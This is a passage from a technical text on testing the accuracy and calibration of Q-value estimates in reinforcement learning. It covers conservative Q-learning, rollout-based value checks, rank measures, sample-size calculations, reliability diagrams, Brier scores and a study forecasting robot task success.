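Taking the higher number creates an upward bias when outcomes are random, as does the lower-bound penalty of Abraham and colleagues. Suppose an episode always leads to a final gamble with a 2% chance of success, and γ = 1. The correct value is 0.02 at every step. One step before the gamble, the target is 1 in the 2% of episodes that succeed and 0.02 in the rest, so it averages about 0.04. The estimate reaches 0.20 ten steps before the gamble and 0.64 fifty steps before. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overestimate values and hinder learning when rewards are dense.

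Wilcox and colleagues also report that the Q-values of AWAC, an algorithm pretrained on the demonstrations, fell sharply in a navigation task once the agent added its own experience to the demonstrations. With the modified target, they stayed relatively constant. The researchers think this probably contributed to the modified version's better performance, but caution that too many factors were involved for a firm conclusion. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the estimates were wrong, because the plot shows an average over training samples, which falls when failures join a buffer of demonstrations even if every estimate stays the same.

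In *Fill in the Blanks*, Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025) also start from demonstrations, and assign a value of γᵏ to a state k steps before success. They describe two opposite risks for a neural network. Trained only on successes, it may overestimate actions missing from the demonstrations. Later, as the agent collects mostly failures, zero targets may erase what the network learned from the demonstrations. Filling half of each batch with demonstrations helped little, because most demonstration transitions also have no reward.

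One remedy is to keep training on the demonstration returns, in a separate batch. Agents trained this way learned two simulated tasks from as little as one demonstration. The method uses the return of a successful demonstration as a lower bound on the optimal value, and this bound is guaranteed only if transitions are deterministic.

### Actions missing from the data

An agent that trains only on a fixed dataset cannot test its value estimates for actions missing from the data. Suppose that in every recorded episode a robot grips a cup by the handle, and 80% of the attempts succeed. The network also outputs a value for gripping the rim, although the data contain no outcomes for that action. If the network overestimates this value at 0.95, the Q-learning target uses it because it is higher than the handle's value, and the error spreads to the values of earlier steps. An agent that could act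 would try the rim and discover the error. With fixed data the error can persist, and the maximum in the target tends to select the unseen actions whose values are most overestimated.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Aviral Kumar and three co-authors introduced in 2020, lowers such values deliberately. It adds a penalty that pushes down the values of actions the learned policy π prefers and pushes up the values of actions in the data. In a simple version with a table of values, each update gives

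Q(s, a) = target − α [π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]

where β is the behaviour policy and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two actions both have a target of 0.5, the data contain action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and π chooses each half the time. With α = 0.05, the value of A becomes 0.52 and that of B becomes 0.30. The average under π is 0.41, below the correct 0.5, but the value of A is too high. The method's lower bound thus applies to the policy's average value and not to every action. If B never appears in the data, no target holds its value up, and the penalty can push it down without limit.

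These values are miscalibrated by design, and bootstrapping passes the reductions back to earlier steps. A supervisor who reads 0.1 as a 10% chance of success may reject a policy that usually works. The low values still protect an agent that cannot check its estimates, provided the ranking of actions remains useful. In sparse-reward tests by Wilcox and colleagues, CQL trained on demonstrations and then on the agent's own experience, and it made almost no progress on three of the five tasks. With the higher targets described above, it learned all three reliably.

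Values that are too low can do harm once the agent starts to act. Suppose a pretrained policy succeeds 60% of the time but its critic outputs 0.05. The agent tries a new action that succeeds 20% of the time, learns a value close to 0.2 for it, and switches to the worse action. Basiri Azad and Boedecker note that many methods lose performance when they move from pretraining to acting, especially when rewards are sparse.

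Cal-QL, which Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by stopping the penalty at a floor. It calls a critic calibrated if, in every state in the data, its average value for the learned policy is at least the true value of a reference policy μ:

average of Q(s, a) over actions from π ≥ Vμ(s)

Cal-QL usually takes the behaviour policy as its reference and estimates that policy's value from recorded returns. Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on AntMaze and other tasks, and it generally improved more than CQL once the agent began to act.

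The word "calibrated" does not have its usual meaning here. If the behaviour policy succeeds 10% of the time and the learned policy 60%, a critic that outputs 0.10 meets the definition although its estimate is too low by 0.50. An output of 0.90 would also meet it, and only the conservative penalty discourages values that high. The floor also depends on the recorded returns. If the dataset contains no successes, the floor is 0 and rules out very little. If successes from a policy that succeeds 2% of the time have been oversampled to make up half of the dataset, the estimated floor at the start of an episode is 0.5, far above that policy's true value.

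## Comparing Q-values with returns from fresh rollouts

A recorded return reflects the policy that collected it, so it can't show whether a Q-value is right for the target policy. The direct test is to run the target policy again and measure its returns. This requires a simulator or a robot that can be reset many times. Without either, testers have to use logged data and make extra assumptions.

### The procedure

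If the simulator can save and restore its state, the test has seven steps:

1. Stop training and save a copy of the network. The greedy policy changes whenever the Q-values do, so returns gathered during training would mix many policies.
2. Fix the target policy, usually the saved network's greedy policy or the saved actor.
3. Run the policy for many episodes and save simulator states along the way, preferably one per episode.
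4. Restore a saved state, note the Q-value of the action under test, and force the agent to take that action, even if the policy would choose another.
5. Let the target policy choose every later action until the episode ends.
6. Add up the rewards from the forced action onwards, with the same clipping, bonuses and discount factor as in training.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with new random numbers and average the returns.

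The Q-value minus this average estimates the value error. Suppose a robot gets a single reward of 1 for success, γ is 0.99 and the Q-value is 0.60. Six of ten rollouts succeed, each after a delay of 20 steps, so each success gives a return of 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. The average return is 0.49, so the Q-value appears to be 0.11 too high. Comparing the Q-value with the success rate of 60% would have shown no error. But the average of ten such returns has a standard error of about 0.13, so these rollouts can't establish an error of 0.11.

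### The mean gap

Nagarajan and colleagues used a simpler version that needs no saved states. After every 250,000 steps of training, they ran the agent for 125,000 steps with one random action in a thousand. For each step of each completed game, they recorded the Q-value of the action taken and the discounted sum of clipped rewards that followed. Their measure is

mean gap = average Q-value − average realised return

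If the average Q-value is higher than the average return, the network is overestimating. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared similar averages in 2015, but they took the returns from the best policy learned, which may not have been the policy whose Q-values they plotted. The newer measure uses the same network and the same steps for both averages.

When an episode is cut off at 30 minutes (27,000 steps), the network's last Q-value replaces the missing rewards, as in the earlier checklist. This makes the test partly circular, because the return used to check the Q-values depends partly on one of them. The effect is small, because at γ = 0.99 the last Q-value has a weight below 0.005 for more than 98% of the steps in such an episode. In 37 of the 57 games, no evaluation episode reached the limit.

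The same shortcut would be misleading in a short task. Suppose a robot never succeeds, every episode stops after 200 steps, and the critic outputs 0.5 everywhere. The true gap is 0.5, but filling in the last Q-value gives a measured gap of 0.29. If the time limit is not part of the task, letting the rollout continue past it is better. At γ = 0.99, about 460 extra steps are enough, because a single reward of 1 after that adds less than 0.01 to the return.

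Nagarajan and colleagues also discarded any game still in progress when the 125,000 steps ran out. Longer games are more likely to be cut off, so this biases the sample slightly towards short games. If every game runs to its length limit, only four complete games fit into one evaluation. Fixing the number of episodes in advance and finishing all of them avoids this bias.

### Errors that cancel in the average

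The mean gap between Q-values and rollout returns can be zero even when the Q-values have large errors, because errors of opposite sign cancel. For example, if the true value is 0.9 in half of the states an agent visits and 0.1 in the other half, a Q-function that predicts 0.5 everywhere is off by 0.4 in every state, yet its errors average to zero.

| | Q-value where the truth is 0.9 | Q-value where the truth is 0.1 | Mean gap | Typical error |
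|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Critic C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |

Critic C has the states the wrong way round, and the mean gap does not distinguish it from a perfect critic.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, therefore looked at the spread of the errors as well. They ran separate analysis episodes with the current policy and subtracted the discounted return from the Q-value at every state-action pair it visited. Because returns change a lot during training, they divided each difference by the size of the average return:

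normalised bias = [Q(s, a) − Qπ(s, a)] / |average Qπ|

"Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning: Learning Fast Without a Model" reports the mean and standard deviation of the normalized difference between Q-values and returns from fresh rollouts. It argues that the standard deviation matters just as much as the mean, since a uniform error leaves the agent's choices unchanged. On a simulated four-legged robot, the paper's algorithm, REDQ, had a small and nearly uniform underestimate. Soft actor-critic, with the same high number of updates per step, had errors that varied widely between states, and it learned poorly.

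The mean and standard deviation of the normalised bias are both hard to apply to sparse rewards. When the only reward is a 1 for success, a single return depends mostly on luck. If the agent succeeds 2% of the time and a perfect critic outputs 0.02, the estimate minus the return is −0.98 after a success and 0.02 after a failure. The standard deviation is 0.14, or 7 after dividing by the average return, even though the critic has no error. If no episode succeeds, the average return is zero and the normalised bias is undefined. Normalising also makes the same error look very different as the agent improves, since 0.01 is half of an average return of 0.02 but about 1% of an average return of 0.8. Reporting the raw gap alongside the normalised bias avoids this confusion.

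Two independent rollouts from the same state and action are enough to remove the luck from the squared error. If they return G₁ and G₂, the product

(Q − G₁)(Q − G₂)

equals the squared value error on average, because the chance parts of the two returns are unrelated and cancel. A single product means little and can even be negative. Averaged over many states, the products estimate the mean squared value error, and for the perfect critic above that average is zero.

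### Testing the actions an agent does not choose

An ordinary episode gives a return only for the actions the agent took. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its episodes don't test the other Q-values, even though its choice of action depends on them too.

The untested values can be badly wrong. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained teams of eight simulated firefighting agents that share one reward, based on how much burning each step adds. To estimate the credit for each action, Moghaddasi restored saved moments, forced each of an agent's 20 actions in turn, and played every branch to the end 16 times. An action's credit is its value minus the average value of all the agent's actions, with each action weighted in the average by how often the policy picks it.

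Four critics predicted the returns of the chosen actions well, explaining 91% to 95% of the variance. But their errors in estimating credit were 9 to 16 times as large as the credit that the replays measured, so assigning zero credit to every action would have been more accurate. At earlier moments, with 64 replays per action, the errors were 20 to 42 times as large as the measured credit, because averaging removed noise that had made the measured credit look larger.

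Both results can hold because an error that is small relative to the return can be large relative to the effect of one action. The critics' predictions of the return were typically off by 0.012 to 0.016, about a hundred times the measured credit for an action, which was typically between 0.00007 and 0.00017. These rewards are not sparse, so the ratios may not apply elsewhere. Moghaddasi's proof is more general. It shows that a critic free to learn any function can fit every recorded return exactly and still give any value to an action that nobody took.

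Atari games allow forced-action tests because their emulator can save and restore a game. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes a save command that stores the console's memory, registers and address counters. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) points out that paddle controllers, unlike joysticks, keep state outside the memory, so saving the memory alone is not always enough. The tester also has to save any state the agent keeps, such as DQN's last four frames, because the wrong frames would change the Q-value being tested.

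Machado and colleagues recommend a 25% chance of repeating the previous action in Atari, which delays the action being tested in a quarter of the rollouts. The average should include those rollouts, because the Q-value predicts what follows from choosing the action in that environment. The tester must also restore the previous action before each rollout, since the environment may repeat it.

A simple way to check that a state has been restored correctly is to play the same actions from it twice with the same random numbers and compare the returns. *MA-WAM* included this check in its test of planned action sequences, and the returns matched to the last bit. After the check, each rollout needs new random numbers, or all the rollouts will be identical.

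It helps to give all the actions under comparison the same set of random numbers. The variance of the difference between two returns is

Var(G_A − G_B) = Var(G_A) + Var(G_B) − 2 Cov(G_A, G_B)

so anything that makes the two returns rise and fall together reduces the noise. Suppose action A succeeds 50% of the time and B 48%. With independent random numbers, the variance of the difference is 0.50. If shared numbers mean that B succeeds only when A does, the variance is about 0.02, and the same precision takes about 25 times fewer rollouts. In one of Moghaddasi's tests, which replayed a single step, independent numbers made the variance 934 times larger. The benefit is likely to shrink over long rollouts as the branches drift apart. When Moghaddasi played to the end of the episode, even 256 replays per action were too few to rank one agent's 20 actions reliably.

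### Ranking actions within a state

Returns for several actions from the same state can also be used to test discrimination, or how well the critic ranks those actions. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of action pairs that the critic puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one. It should be computed separately for each state and then averaged, because pooling actions from different states mostly tests whether the critic ranks good states above bad ones.

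*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) shows that a critic can rank goals well but actions much less well. Singh tested critics trained to distinguish goals that a robot later reached from unrelated goals, and they did so almost perfectly on eight simulated tasks. In one maze task, Singh then fixed the state and goal and had each critic rank 64 possible actions. The best of these critics had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.90 for a critic trained by bootstrapping. Singh acknowledges that the reference ranking favours the bootstrapped critic, because other bootstrapped networks produced it.

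Rollouts gave a less dramatic result. Singh restored 102 states, took each critic's preferred action and let one fixed policy finish the episode. Compared with a random action, the bootstrapped critic's choice raised the average return by 0.012 and the other critic's by 0.007, a difference within the noise. A single action in an episode of up to 300 seldom determines whether the robot arrives. Using the same policy to finish every episode makes the comparison between critics fair, but to test whether a Q-value's level is accurate, the rollout has to follow that critic's own target policy.

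Regret is often more useful than a rank correlation. It is the return of the best action minus the return of the action the critic prefers, so it stays small when the critic confuses two nearly equal actions. However, maximisation bias makes regret easy to overstate. If 18 actions all succeed half the time and each gets ten rollouts, the best average will be about 0.78, giving an estimated regret of 0.28 when the true regret is zero. Testers can avoid this by finding the best action with half of the rollouts and measuring its return with the other half.

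When every action from a state gives the same return, the returns don't rank the actions, so a rank correlation can't be computed. This happened in 19 to 47 of the 64 cases, depending on which of Moghaddasi's four critics was tested. Such ties will be common with sparse rewards, since all the rollouts from a state may fail. A report of within-state rank correlations should therefore give the number of states left out.

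### Choosing which states to test

When most states are far from any reward, averaging over all of them can hide large errors near the reward. Suppose successful and failed episodes both last 1,000 steps, 2% of episodes succeed, and success gives a reward of 1 on the last step. With γ = 0.99, the average return over all steps is about 0.002. A network that outputs 0 everywhere then has a mean gap of only −0.002, although it is wrong by 1 on the final step of every successful episode.

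One remedy is to group states by predicted value, as for a calibration curve, and run rollouts from the same number of states in each group. The groups might be below 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.5, and above 0.5. This method finds overestimates efficiently because the rare high predictions get as many rollouts as the common low ones. It is poor at finding underestimates because a state wrongly valued at 0 is in the lowest group with thousands of states that really do lead to no reward.

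The tester can sample states by their distance to the reward. Singh's queries, for example, included 500 with goals 1 to 10 steps ahead, 500 with goals 11 to 30 steps ahead and 500 with goals 31 to 60 steps ahead. If the tester picks states because a success followed them, the original returns can't be used to check the Q-values, since all of them are successes by selection. Only new rollouts from the restored states give a fair estimate of the expected return.

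An agent that never succeeds provides no states near a reward, so these must come from demonstrations or another agent's exploration. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) trains agents by returning them to saved states they are uncertain about and having them explore from there. In Montezuma's Revenge, the highest score during data collection was 14,300, while the learned policy scored 7,100. A tester could use saved states from such runs to check Q-values in parts of the game that the policy doesn't reach by itself. Q-value errors there matter for what the agent could learn but not for predicting its current performance, so they are best reported separately.

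Equal sampling also changes the overall average. If 95% of visited states have low predictions with no error, and 5% have high predictions that are 0.30 too high, testing equal numbers from both groups gives an average gap of 0.15. Weighting each group by its share of visits gives the correct average of 0.015. The critic is nearly right on average even though its high predictions are unreliable.

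### How many rollouts are enough

With a single reward of 1 and γ = 1, each rollout either succeeds or fails. If the true success rate is p, the standard error after n independent rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a success rate of 2% and a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, this gives

n = 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² = 784

Those 784 rollouts would contain about 16 successes, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 1% to 3%. The table compares this with other success rates.

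| True success rate | Rollouts for a standard error of 0.5 points | Rollouts for a standard error of a quarter of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 16 |
| 10% | 3,600 | 144 |
| 2% | 784 | 784 |
| 0.1% | 40 | about 16,000 |

When successes are rare, a small number of rollouts can estimate the success rate with low absolute error but still fail to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. At either rate, 40 rollouts will probably contain no successes. Even 300 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive failures.

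With discounting, the table still gives upper limits if its first column is read as the true Q-value, because a return between 0 and 1 with mean Q has a variance of at most Q(1 − Q).

Comparing actions takes many rollouts when success is rare. Distinguishing a 2% chance of success from a 3% chance, with a difference of two standard errors, takes about 1,950 independent rollouts of each action. For all 18 Atari actions, that is about 35,000 rollouts from a single state. Testing two or three actions per state and spreading the rollouts over more states is usually more sensible. If only the mean gap between Q-values and returns matters, one rollout from each of many states is most efficient.

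A finding of "no difference" is informative only if the test could have detected one. Singh chose 0.012 as the smallest difference worth detecting before checking how precise the results for a simulated humanoid were. When the first interval was too wide, Singh enlarged the humanoid sample from 102 to 408 states. For a four-legged robot, the intervals extended about 0.026 either side of the estimate, so Singh does not treat the lack of a clear difference there as evidence that none exists.

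### Many states, few outcomes

All these calculations assume independent rollouts, but returns from states in the same episode are not independent. Suppose a tester runs ten episodes and takes 100 states from each. With one reward at the end and γ = 1, all 100 states in an episode have the same return, so the thousand returns contain only ten outcomes. If half the episodes succeed, treating the thousand returns as independent gives a standard error of 0.016, while the correct figure is about 0.16.

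The usual remedy is a bootstrap over whole episodes (a resampling method, unrelated to bootstrapped targets). The tester draws ten episodes at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean gap using all the states from each drawn episode. The tester repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Moghaddasi went further and took only one moment from each episode, then resampled the episodes 10,000 times.

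Resampling cannot produce outcomes that never occurred. If all ten episodes fail, every resample contains only failures, and the interval for the success rate shrinks to 0, even though ten failures are consistent with success rates up to about 26%. With so few successes, calculating the upper limit directly from the number of episodes is safer.

Returns from the same episode are less dependent on each other when rewards are frequent. At γ = 0.99, two returns that start 500 steps apart in the same Atari game share little discounted reward, so a long game contains many nearly separate returns. An evaluation of 125,000 steps can therefore be ample for a game with frequent scoring but contain only a handful of outcomes for a game that gives its reward at the end.

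Resampling episodes also covers only one trained network. Another training run with the same settings may produce a critic with quite different errors, and more rollouts from the first network won't reveal this. Nagarajan and colleagues trained five agents per game with each algorithm and plotted the overestimation of every run as well as the average.

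## Calibration curves and scoring rules for predicted success

A reliability diagram, or calibration curve, is the usual way to examine calibration in more detail than the mean gap allows. The tester collects one prediction and one outcome from each of many episodes, groups predictions of similar size, and plots each group's success rate against its average prediction. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise, and points below the diagonal mean that the predictions are too high.

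For discounted Q-values, the vertical axis has to show the average discounted return instead of the success rate.

The diagram shows some errors that cancel in the mean gap. In the earlier example, Critic C, which predicted higher values in bad states than in good ones, would have both its points far from the diagonal. Critic B, which predicted 0.5 everywhere, would have its only point on the diagonal, so it is calibrated even though it doesn't distinguish good states from bad ones.

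### ECE and the Brier score

Suppose a critic makes 1,000 independent predictions, each taking one of three values. The last three columns of the table show what the group of predictions at each value contributes to two common summary scores.

| Prediction | Number | Successes | Success rate | Gap | ECE | Brier: calibration | Brier: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900 | 9 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.0089 |
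| 0.30 | 80 | 12 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.012 | 0.0018 | 0.0102 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 |
| All | 1,000 | 31 | 3.1% | | 0.027 | 0.0037 | 0.0241 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between prediction and success rate, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in group k) × |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the group's average prediction and qₖ is its success rate. The result of 0.027 looks small because 90% of the predictions are off by only one percentage point. The top group is off by 30 points but contributes only 0.006 to the total. If a supervisor let a robot work alone whenever the critic output 0.80, half of those attempts would fail, rather than the expected fifth.

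The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true estimate of the probability. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split used in the table. In a group with prediction p and success rate q, the average squared error is

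q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures calibration. The second is small when each group nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so it measures how informative the grouping is. For this critic, the two terms are 0.0037 and 0.0241, which add up to 0.0278.

A constant forecast of 0.031, the overall success rate, has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.0300. Its ECE is better than the critic's, even though it does not distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. The critic has the better Brier score because it separates attempts with different success rates, which improves the score more than its poor calibration worsens it.

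Replacing the critic's three outputs with 0.01, 0.15 and 0.50 would bring its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.0241 on these data. The ranking would stay the same, so the ROC-AUC, a common measure of discrimination, would too. The ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 82% for the critic and 50% for any constant forecast.

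### Bins, base rates and rare successes

Real Q-values rarely repeat exactly, so the tester has to group them into bins. With ten bins of equal width, nearly all the predictions of a sparse-reward critic fall between 0 and 0.1. As *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out, opposite errors within one bin can cancel out. Suppose half the predictions in the lowest bin are 0.01 and succeed 9% of the time, and the other half are 0.09 and succeed 1% of the time. The average prediction and the success rate are both 5%, so the measured gap is zero. The higher bins may contain almost no samples, a problem that *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) describes for equal-width bins in general.

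Bins with equal numbers of predictions can hide errors in the highest predictions. If the tester sorts the 1,000 predictions above into ten bins of 100, the last bin combines the 80 predictions of 0.30 with the 20 of 0.80. Its average prediction is 0.40 and its success rate is 22%, so the bin shows a gap of 18 points, although the gap for the predictions of 0.80 is 30 points.

Binning also affects the Brier split. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the split is exact only for a predictor that outputs each bin's average. In the example with opposite errors, the two terms add up to 0.0475, but the actual predictions have a Brier score of 0.0523.

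Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, let the data determine the bins. Their procedure sorts the outcomes by prediction and starts with each outcome in its own bin. It then merges neighbouring bins wherever the average outcome falls as the prediction rises, until the curve never goes down. This removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but a critic that ranks states backwards gets a flat curve instead of a falling one. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator is guaranteed to approach the true calibration error as the data grow without some assumption about how success rates vary with the predictions.

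Sampling noise inflates ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the usual estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. If the critic in the table were perfectly calibrated, chance would produce an ECE of about 0.008. But the overstatement in the top group is too large to attribute to chance, because with a true success rate of 80%, ten or fewer successes in 20 attempts would occur about 0.3% of the time.

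Brier scores are hard to compare between tasks because they depend on the base rate, the overall share of successes. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25 if half the attempts succeed, 0.030 if 3.1% do and 0.001 if 0.1% do. A score of 0.03 would be excellent in the first task but no better than this constant forecast in the second. Reporting the constant forecast's score alongside the critic's therefore helps. In the example, the critic improves on the constant forecast by only 7%, and a network that outputs 0 everywhere is only 3% worse than the constant forecast.

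With so few successes, even that 7% is uncertain. The critic's Brier score is 0.0022 lower than the constant forecast's, but the standard error of this difference is 0.0039. A difference of this size would reach two standard errors with about 12,000 independent predictions. The 1,000 predictions are enough to show that predictions in the top group are far too high, but not that the critic has a better Brier score than a constant forecast.

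Adding extra successes to the test set distorts the measured calibration, much as oversampling successes in training distorts the Q-values. If half of the test data were successes, the group with predictions of 0.30 would have a success rate of 85%, and its predictions would look far too low even though they are twice as high as they should be.

An overall score can also hide errors on the outcome that matters most. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (2026) reports that medical classifiers had much larger calibration errors for positive cases than for negative ones, regardless of the number of bins.

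### Forecasting a robot's success during an episode

A robot's chance of success changes as it works, so a forecast needs testing at several moments in an episode. Shelly Francis-Meretzki and three colleagues did this in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their sequential Brier score at step t is the average over episodes of

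[f(hₜ) − y]²

where hₜ is the history the predictor has received up to step t, f(hₜ) is its forecast and y is 1 if the episode eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. At each step the score splits into the same two terms as before.

According to the paper's main theorem, the predictor that minimises the score outputs the reward received so far plus the policy's Q-value. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, no reward has been received yet, so the best forecast is the undiscounted Q-value. This is because when a history leads to success with probability v, a forecast of f has an expected squared error of v(1 − v) + (f − v)², which is smallest when f = v. At v = 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24 and a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.28.

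Bootstrapping and training directly on final outcomes have the same ideal solution, so this result does not by itself favour bootstrapping. Only experiments can show which method gets closer to that solution with limited data. A predictor can also be calibrated without having learned the value function, as with the constant forecast.

The bootstrapped method, TDQC, works as follows:

1. Record episodes of the finished policy and label each one as a success or a failure.
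2. Create a predictor network and a frozen copy of it.
3. For each step before the last, train the predictor towards the frozen copy's forecast at the next step.
4. At the last step, train it towards the label, 1 or 0.
5. Update the frozen copy from time to time and repeat.

The predictor is a separate network from the robot's own critic. The researchers fitted it to a fixed policy after the policy was trained. The study therefore shows how well value learning can forecast success, but it doesn't test the Q-values that an agent uses while it learns.

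The researchers tested the robot models OpenVLA, UniVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. The simulated LIBERO tasks provided 500 episodes per model, and recordings of two real robot arms provided 532 (WidowX) and 780 (Franka). Each predictor was trained on some tasks and tested on others, with results averaged over 21 random splits. The baseline, SAFE, is a recurrent network that takes the robot model's internal features as input and uses the final outcome as its training target at every step. The table compares SAFE's results on unseen tasks with those of the same kind of network trained by TDQC. The constant-forecast column is calculated from each model's overall success rate.

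| Robot model and tasks | Success rate | Brier, constant | Brier, SAFE | Brier, TDQC | ROC-AUC, SAFE | ROC-AUC, TDQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 52% | 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 69.0 | 65.1 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 46% | 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 91% | 0.09 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 68.1 | 64.3 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 60% | 0.24 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
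| π0-FAST, Franka | 50% | 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 56.7 | 68.4 |
| π0, LIBERO | 82% | 0.15 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 65.0 | 82.9 |

TDQC had the better Brier score in five of the six cases. It did worse for π0-FAST on LIBERO, but that difference could be due to chance because the scores varied so much between splits (standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.060).

The results for OpenVLA on LIBERO show why one score is not enough. The SAFE network ranked episodes better than chance, yet its Brier score was slightly worse than a constant forecast's, so its probabilities must have been far from the actual success rates. TDQC improved the Brier score from 0.255 to 0.218 but lowered the ROC-AUC from 69.0 to 65.1. The contrast was stronger for a simpler, non-recurrent network, where TDQC improved the Brier score in five of six cases compared with ordinary outcome training but lowered the ROC-AUC in all six.

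The researchers' choice of training settings may explain part of this pattern. They chose SAFE's settings for the best ROC-AUC and TDQC's for the best Brier score. The two metrics also use different forecasts, because ROC-AUC takes the highest failure score up to the length of the task's shortest episode.

Training also gave successes and failures equal total weight, which distorts the probabilities when one of them is rare. This may have hurt the forecasts for UniVLA and π0, which usually succeed. It can't explain the improvement on Franka, where half the episodes of each task were successes by design. Because of that even split, calibration on the Franka recordings doesn't carry over to a robot with a different success rate.

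Episode length may also help the predictor. LIBERO episodes stop at success or after 520 steps, so an episode still running at step 500 will probably fail, whatever the robot is doing. TDQC also improved the Brier score on WidowX, where every episode lasts exactly 50 steps.

Forecasts did not transfer between robots. A TDQC predictor trained on LIBERO with OpenVLA's action probabilities scored 0.413 on WidowX, much worse than a constant forecast, while one trained on WidowX scored 0.192. Forecasts also got worse when the training data had too few examples of one outcome. Keeping only 30% of the failed episodes in the training data barely changed the Brier score (0.100 instead of 0.097), but keeping 10% raised it to 0.135 and reduced the ROC-AUC from 82.9 to 59.5. None of the six policies had a low success rate, so the study doesn't show how the method would perform at a success rate of 2%.

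Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose actions. At each step, OpenVLA proposed ten actions, a simulator computed where each would lead, and the robot took the one with the highest forecast. On three unseen tasks, the robot succeeded 55% of the time with the TDQC predictor and 50% with the outcome-trained one, both higher than with OpenVLA alone. But choosing actions this way creates a new policy, so the forecasts, which describe the old one, would need testing again.

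### Why bootstrapping can help here

Bootstrapped errors add up over long chains, as the earlier combination-lock experiments showed, but in the robot study bootstrapping usually beat training on outcomes. The study avoids several problems that affect Q-learning. The policy never changes, so the true values don't change while the network learns them. All the data come from that policy, so the next recorded step shows what the policy does, and training never requires a value for an action missing from the data. The target also contains no maximum over actions, which removes maximisation bias.

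Short episodes are only part of the answer. By the square-root law given earlier, a TD loss of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical error of 0.07 over the 50 steps of a WidowX episode, but 0.23 over the 520 steps of the longest LIBERO episodes. The longest combination lock was about eight times as long as those LIBERO episodes.

Outcome training, the alternative to bootstrapping, is also weaker on LIBERO than on the lock. The lock has no randomness, so a single complete run of the right policy gives the exact value of every state it passes through. A robot's success depends partly on chance, and each LIBERO predictor had only 210 independent outcomes to learn from, one per training episode.

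Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, explain how bootstrapping uses such data more efficiently. In their example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page. Some visitors click through to a shared checkout page, and a few of those buy something. A Monte Carlo estimate for each version uses only the sales from that version. Bootstrapping multiplies the version's click rate by the checkout page's sale rate, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 versions.

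The gain can be large when sales are rare. Suppose each version gets 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click, and 5% of those who click buy. A version then makes about five sales, and the Monte Carlo estimate of its value has a standard error of about 45% of that value. The bootstrapped estimate has a standard error of about 10%, because it combines a click rate from 1,000 visitors with a sale rate from 10,000 clicks.

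Cheikhi and Russo prove that the benefit of bootstrapping depends on how often different trajectories pass through the same states. In a simulated chain of 120 steps with five states at each step, bootstrapping reduced the mean squared error about fivefold for the values of individual states and up to 100-fold for the difference in value between two states. These results are for tables of values and a fixed policy, so they don't include the fitting errors of a neural network.

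Pooling causes bias if the shared state omits something that affects the outcome. If one version of the web page misleads visitors, they may be less likely to buy at the checkout, but the pooled sale rate averages over the versions. A robot's loose grip and firm grip may likewise look the same on camera. Giving the predictor the whole history reduces this problem, but then no two episodes share exactly the same state. The recurrent networks in the robot study can therefore pool data only to the extent that they treat similar histories alike. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues did not measure how much of their improvement came from pooling.

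Outcome training may have another disadvantage, which *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls value flattening. All steps in an episode share one target, so the loss pushes their predictions towards the same value, even if the true chance of success changed during the episode.

### Returns other than success and failure

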